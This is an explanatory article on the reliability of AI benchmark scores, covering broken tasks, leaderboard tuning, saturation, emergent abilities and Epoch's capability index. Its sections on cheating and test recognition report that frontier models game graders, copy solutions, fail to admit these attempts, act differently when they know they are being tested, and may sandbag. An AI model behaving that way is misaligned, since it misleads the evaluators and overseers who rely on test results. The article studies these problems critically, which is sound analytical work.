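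The same calculation for the starting score of 23.3% gives a pass rate of at most 33% on the sound tasks. That rate must have risen by at least 38 points, so the broken tasks cannot explain the whole gain. Memorised or copied solutions could explain part of it, because they also produce passes on sound tasks. OpenAI found in its February audit that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

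A public chart of scores on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that models got much better at writing code that passes tests of this kind. It does not reliably distinguish between two models near the top whose scores differ by a few points, and it does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### Tuning a model to a leaderboard

A developer can raise a model's score without training it on the test questions, either by training it on problems in the same format or by building several versions and submitting whichever does best. The model may have become more capable, but part of the gain can be specific to the test.

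The best-known dispute over scores that overstate ability concerned LMArena (then also known as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and its Maverick version ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the site. But visitors had voted on an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one it released to the public. LMArena changed its policies in response.

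Later that month, researchers at several universities and at Cohere, a competing developer, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. They argued that private testing favoured the few large companies that used it most. LMArena replied that it invited every developer to submit models, and that it was not unfair to the others if one developer chose to submit more.

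Equal access to private testing would answer the complaint about fairness between companies, but the score could still be too high. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and the random error in each rating is typically 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. On the usual chess scale, that turns an even match into an expected win rate of 53%, a small error but enough to change the order of closely matched models. The error disappears if the site discards the private votes and rates the released model on new ones.

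New votes don't remove the effect if the variants really differ. The winner may be the variant whose tone or length visitors like best, in which case it will keep winning on the site. Those wins aren't evidence that its reasoning is better or its facts more reliable, and the developer may not have improved either. Testing the same ability in another format can help show whether the gain carries over.

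### Models that exploit the scoring

An agent that can use tools sometimes gets credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers built it. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which the model finds the answer during the test, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic grader without fulfilling the purpose of the task.

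Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the center's past test records for cheating. Successes due to cheating made up at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for finding the solution and 0.2% for gaming the grader. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the figure was 4.8%. Cheating at the rates found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified would barely change an average score, but a rate of 4.8% could easily reverse a close ranking.

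Cheating can make a result unusable. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and it estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

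| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the test suite has over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to an entire day of human work, so a figure of 270 hours is far beyond the length of any task METR tested.

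METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. A safety judgement that was supposed to rest on an independent measurement relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR also had to let OpenAI review the post, though it says it changed no conclusions as a result. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update on publicly available models, reported that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

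Other developers' models cheat too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its cybersecurity tests. Every model AISI had tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's brief digest of the findings, *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*.

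These rates count attempts to cheat, so the published scores are not necessarily too high by the same amount. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. However, the rates are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that detected the attempts may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not consistently admit to attempts. They described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

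AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects that the details of training matter more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan, an AI security startup, found rates of exploiting the scoring that ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the rates differ so much, testers can't correct every model's score by the same amount. If two models are equally able and only one exploits a weak grader, the test will rank that one higher. Gray Swan was looking for this behaviour, so its rates don't measure how much of an ordinary benchmark score comes from cheating.

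### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning, where testers can count it, or only in its internal activity. It matters for measurement if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Most of the worry is about models that behave better when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The share for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very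 tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

In OpenAI's own evidence, test scores understated how well models behave in real use. Researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models on a safety test of whether they respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

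The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they presumably mistook genuine warnings for tricks. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer.

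Anthropic measures awareness by having an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review records of automated safety audits. A judge then scores each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which count what models state in their reasoning.

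cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness influences the model but says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. This is a fair criticism. If awareness influenced 43% of the records, the model's real rate of bad behaviour could be higher than the audit found, lower, or about the same.

On tests of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The score would then understate what the model can do, and the developer might release it with too few safeguards. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 Risk Report, whether humans instruct the model to do it or the model chooses to. Anthropic also thinks that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

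Testers have looked for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The method depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and that evidence has become harder to interpret. When Apollo Research, another outside tester, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. As Transformer points out, the model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them and left this out of its reasoning.

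Making tests more realistic is only a temporary remedy. OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Replaying real, anonymised conversations doesn't fully solve this, because the tester still has to simulate the replies from the model's tools, and an inconsistency in those replies can reveal the test.

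## Reading a rapid gain on a single benchmark

Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from 6% to 98%. A rise this fast may reflect a sudden jump in ability, but steady progress also produces a steep rise on a single test. The way authors choose their questions also lowers the starting score.

The FrontierMath scores come from two versions of the test. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for the leader, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 0% for most other leading models. The leader's score amounts to three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI then kept private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of models with unusually large computing budgets, reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with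 a corrected set of 43, so some of the later rise may come from a better answer key. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere when an OpenAI model leads.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. AI models had by then, between them, solved every problem at least once, which is a weaker achievement than one model solving all of them every time.

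Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, rose by more than 60 percentage points in under six months. ARC Prize's paper introducing the benchmark reported 0.5% for the best frontier model in March 2026, and its July post on Claude Opus 5 reported 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for Astra on the Standard scaffold.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a score of 8.3% for OpenAI's o1 at the exam's launch in January 2025 and 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly too optimistic. The top score listed in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* was 54.8% in November 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

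| Benchmark | Date | Best score found | Model | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | o4-mini | Original set of 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Autumn 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Original set of 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Task set changed: 43 problems, corrected |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private games |
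| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | Standard scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra | Scaffold changed: Provider Adapter |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.3% | o1 | First version |
| Humanity's Last Exam | February 2026 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Task set changed in April 2025: final 2,500 questions |
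| Humanity's Last Exam | November 2026 | 54.8% | Leader of Scale Labs' ranking | Final 2,500 questions |
| HLE-Diamond | November 2026 | 80.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Task set changed: refined subset of 1,000 questions |

### Why steady progress can look like a leap

Specialists in testing often describe the chance of solving an item with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

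Here p is the chance that a model solves the item, and exp is the exponential function. If the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, p is 50%. One more unit of ability raises p to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the same improvement in ability adds far more points to a middling score than to a very low or very high one.

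Suppose all the items in a benchmark are equally difficult and the best models' ability rises by the same amount every month. A score of 5% means that ability is 2.94 units below the difficulty of the items, and a score of 95% means it is 2.94 units above. If the best score takes 14 months to rise from 5% to 95%, ability rises by 0.42 units a month. Scores measured every two months would be 5%, 11%, 22%, 40%, 60%, 78%, 89% and 95%.

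Ability rises at a constant rate throughout this example. The stretch from 27% to 73% covers 1.99 units of ability and takes 4.7 months, which is about a third of the time but just over half of the gain in points. An analyst who compared month 4 with month 10 would see the score rise from 22% to 78% and might conclude that progress had sped up. Another who compared month 10 with month 14 would see a gain of 17 points and might conclude that it had slowed down.

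Real benchmarks mix easier and harder items, which makes the curve less steep. If half the items are two units easier than average and half are two units harder, one unit of ability adds about 11 points near the middle of the range, compared with 24 when all items are equally difficult. The speed at which a benchmark saturates therefore depends partly on how similar its items are in difficulty.

On a logistic scale, the three ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to September fit a steady rise surprisingly well. The best score rose by about 30 points in the four months to July and by about 32 points in the next six weeks, so progress in points per month more than tripled. In logistic units, the gains were 4.5 and then 1.4, or about 1.1 and 1.0 a month. This is only a rough check. A small error in a score near zero makes a large difference in logistic units, and ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions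 a player needs, so they aren't simple shares of items solved. The scores are compatible with steady progress, but three scores are too few to establish it.

Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite pattern, which the logistic curve doesn't explain. Between January 2025 and February 2026 the best score rose by 0.18 units a month. At that rate it would have reached about 84% by November, but the top score in Scale Labs' ranking was 54.8%. The score was in the steep middle of the curve, where steady progress should have raised it fastest. Either progress on these questions slowed, or the two later scores are not comparable because they come from different testers. Mistakes in the answer key may also have limited the best models' scores. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

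### Why percentage points mislead near the ends

A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, though it looks minor on a chart. On the logistic scale, it takes a gain of 0.75 units of ability, which would also raise a score from 50% to 68%. It can also matter a great deal in practice. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 12% of the jobs, while one that gets 95% right finishes 36%.

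Near zero, counting successes makes more sense than counting errors. A model that goes from 1% to 2% makes almost as many errors as before, but it solves twice as many problems. On a logistic scale, this is the same improvement as a rise from 98% to 99%, because both roughly double the ratio of successes to failures. On a chart in percentage points, both gains would be barely visible.

The logistic scale, however, magnifies the effect of chance on scores near 0% and 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so a model that solves 40 scores 97.6% and one that solves 39 scores 95.1%. On the logistic scale, that one-problem difference is as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.

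Converting a score into logistic units also doesn't show how fast ability itself is rising. The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, and a single test provides no outside reference for either. Researchers need many models and many benchmarks to estimate the two separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows how different the result can be. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, a modest difference, while their ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 55 points on the Standard scaffold.

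### New tests begin with questions that models fail

Researchers usually build a new benchmark because the old ones have become too easy, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives this reason. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions and tested each submission on several frontier models. Short-answer questions went on to human review only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter, and human review and later corrections reduced these to 2,500.

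The launch score of 8.3% therefore reflects how strictly the organisers filtered the questions as well as how much the models knew. If the organisers had accepted questions without first testing them on models, the same models would have scored higher, and the rise since launch would look smaller.

A filter of this kind doesn't reduce the starting score to zero, because models are inconsistent. Suppose a model can never solve 500 of 1,000 submitted questions and solves each of the other 500 half the time. If the authors test it once and drop every question it gets right, about 750 remain. When they test the same model again, it solves about 125 of those and scores 17%. A small gain soon after a benchmark's launch may be due only to this inconsistency.

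Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 2% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 11% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, who would then have to find the mistakes in material that few people understand. This may be one reason very hard benchmarks have needed so many corrections.

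Humanity's Last Exam later also dropped questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. Its organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked them by hand before removing any. This is sensible for a test of expert knowledge, but it means the exam leaves out many questions on which AI systems with search tools do well.

HLE-Rolling, a later version of Humanity's Last Exam, replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so a model's score could fall between the two versions even if the model hasn't changed. Scale Labs presents HLE-Rolling as the version for researchers to use once frontier models reach the noise ceiling of the original exam. A trend line that combines scores from both versions will underestimate the progress between them.

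*FrontierMath Erdős* is the clearest case of selection. Adamczewski and Bloom chose its 68 problems from 652 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, no person or AI was known to have solved any of the 68. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none.

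Astra thus scores 98% on one set of very hard mathematics problems and 3% on another. Both scores are informative, but neither measures mathematical ability in general, because each depends on how hard the chosen problems are. The Erdős set also excludes every problem that an AI had solved before August. If a later model scores 50% on it, a chart will show a steep rise from almost nothing, even though AI systems had already settled several open problems by the time the benchmark appeared.

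When a benchmark is built from problems that existing models consistently failed, a later model that solves them has really improved at those problems. But the low starting score reflects how the problems were selected, so it doesn't show that AI had almost no ability in the field when the test came out. For the same reason, a chart on which one benchmark after another climbs from near 0% to near 100% doesn't show that AI started from nothing each time.

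A fixed set of problems has an advantage over the individual successes that developers announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody knows how many problems an AI attempted. A result of 2 out of 68 is unimpressive, but the number of attempts and the budget are stated, and the AI had no human help during the work. That makes it a better baseline for measuring progress than a list of famous theorems.

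### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and 14 of their properties to find out which benchmarks stop separating the best models. It classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Some of its results contradict common advice on how to make a benchmark last.

The study measures saturation with an index based on the five best scores. It divides the gap between the first and the fifth by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R, and then calculates

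saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and 0.37 if the gap equals one standard error. In the study, saturation counts as high when the index is at least 0.7, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual choice in that calculation. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, so the study uses the square root of the number of items to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. It treats a test with 400 items as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items in the formula, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low.

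When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. Counting every item makes the standard errors smaller, so the number of saturated benchmarks could only fall. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more trustworthy than the headline share of saturated benchmarks.

The index also can't distinguish a test that models have nearly completed from one they have barely started, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is. On FrontierMath Erdős, the best of five models solved 2 of 68 problems and the rest solved none, yet the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. The study acknowledges the problem and uses the word "stagnation" for models that are bunched together well below the test's true ceiling, but it adds that the available data often do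 not allow a clear distinction between stagnation and saturation.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. In an analysis of all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more items mean a smaller standard error.

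Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, which is the study's most surprising result for anyone worried about contamination. But this result rests on very little evidence, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy cut the saturation rate from a half to a quarter, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated. The finding doesn't justify publishing test questions, because keeping them private can prevent contamination from inflating scores even if it doesn't delay saturation.

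Expert-written questions did seem to help, since benchmarks that used them were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one of the study's examples of a benchmark that had lasted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on its first version, so expert-written questions may delay saturation by a few years at most. The study found no reliable benefit from asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice, or from covering several languages.

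A saturated benchmark is no longer a good basis for deciding which developer is ahead. It also can't show whether progress has stopped, because a model that improves further has almost no points left to gain. If the test was sound, high scores from several developers are still good evidence that the ability it measures has become common.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether language models gain some abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. This raised safety concerns because tests on a small model would not show what a larger one could do.

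Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the grader gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
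|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an arithmetic test counts only fully correct answers, a model's accuracy per digit can improve gradually while its published score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved much more smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest.

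The reply explained many of the reported jumps, but a poor choice of scoring rule can't account for all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that measure passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring rules.

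The most useful lesson for forecasting is to record partial progress where a task allows it. If a dangerous task has ten stages, counting how many a model completes can give a warning that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The pass-or-fail result still matters, because a sum with nine correct digits and one wrong digit is still wrong. For someone who needs the whole answer, the jump in usefulness can be real even when the underlying improvement was smooth.

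### What follows when models solve a test quickly

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this with ARC Prize's position that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI, because the games are closed environments that respond the same way every time. Astra's other results support the more cautious reading. ASCII.jp reports that it scored 57.9% on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, only about two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

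A high score also doesn't mean that a model is reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the versions in a group. Most of the remaining errors involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

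A quickly solved test shows that AI can now do tasks of that kind, at least when the best model has a suitable scaffold and budget. On ARC-AGI-3, with the scaffold that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. The conclusion that AI can do such tasks doesn't depend on whether ability rose smoothly or suddenly, or on how the games were chosen. It is also reason enough to change some plans. In 2025, test results would have supported a ministry's assumption that AI would fail most problems like those in FrontierMath Tier 4. By September 2026, the ministry would have needed a new assumption.

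## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from several dozen benchmarks into a single score for each model, estimating the model's ability separately from the difficulty of the benchmarks. The score has no maximum, so it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. This makes the index useful for studying whether progress has sped up.

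*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the index. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

### How the index is built

Every model m has an ability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

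This adds a slope to the logistic curve for a single test. A benchmark's slope is steeper when its items are more similar in difficulty.

The software estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes from the benchmark scores, because nobody can observe them directly. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Without the penalty, the estimated ability of a model that scored zero on every benchmark would fall towards minus infinity.

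The paper's data contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. Epoch produced some of the scores itself with a consistent set-up and collected the rest from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

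### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model links the two tests because it has taken both.

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and assume that both slopes are 1, the old model's 27% means an ability of −1, and the middle model's 73% means an ability of 1. The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be one unit above the model's ability, or 2. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, or 3.

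The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy test and the old model would score 5% on the hard one. A tester could check these predictions by running each model on the test it hasn't taken.

The comparison relies entirely on the middle model. Suppose its developer had accidentally trained it on some of the hard test's questions, and it would have scored 12% without that training. Based on that score, the hard test's difficulty would be 3 and the new model's ability 4. Contamination in one model would therefore have made the test look easier than it is and lowered the ability estimate for a different model that was not trained on the questions.

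The assumed slope also affects the results. If the hard test's slope is 2, its difficulty is 1.5 and the new model's ability is 2, only three units above the old model's. Scores from another model that takes both tests would help determine the slope. If that model scores 50% on the easy test, it should score 12% on the hard test with a slope of 1, but 5% with a slope of 2. Real data contains many such overlaps, and the fitted values are a compromise between them.

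### The trend since GPT-4

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would not change them either. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

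The published index uses larger numbers than the paper. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one unit in the paper is worth about 23 points on the index. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

Those averages don't show an acceleration that came before GPT-5. Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Since then it has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the edition of the data. Scores rose at close to that rate from GPT-5 to Astra, so publicly available models show no clear sign of a second acceleration.

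The fitting procedure does not use release dates or computing power. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that the abilities of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over the whole period, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula does not force this pattern, so it is a finding about the models and benchmarks.

Individual scores are reported to one decimal place, but they are not that precise. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans about seven points, or roughly half a year of progress at the recent rate. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but errors of this size are far too small to explain the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

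### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, using the breakpoint date that fit best, and dividing the second slope by the first. On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration.

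They also tried the test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. When they made ability grow twice as fast from a certain date, the test usually detected the change within two or three months, provided that the scores were only moderately noisy. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where the pace stayed the same. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

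A false alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm hard to interpret. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in 20 of 100 periods and the test catches every one. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so three in five of its alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, though by only 40% and from October. The two measures aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and both lean towards work that a program can grade. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

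Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. That is plausible, because every model that set a new record in the paper's data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the estimated breakpoint is several months before such models became common. Either the date is imprecise, which would not be surprising with so few leading models, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

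### Where the index can mislead

A ratio such as 1.95 doesn't depend on where Epoch sets the zero or how large it makes a point, but it does assume that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress, and only the logistic formula makes them equal. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, so the same progress is exponential when measured by time horizon. "Twice as fast" therefore refers only to index points, and doesn't mean that AI systems became twice as useful or took over twice as much work.

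Using a single number also means assuming that models differ along one dimension of ability. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted and actual scores. The formula fit fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, accounting for about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The paper cites a separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found a second dimension in the scores and called it "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding and weakness at vision and mathematics.

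Specialisation of this kind can look like a change in general ability. A developer whose models have been weak at mathematics might spend a year catching up. Its index score would climb quickly, even if its models had improved no faster than before at the coding work customers buy them for.

The choice of benchmarks determines how much each skill counts. The paper's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and the method treats each benchmark as one unit. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, its questions would have about twice the influence, even though no model had answered any new questions. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many testers publish only average scores.

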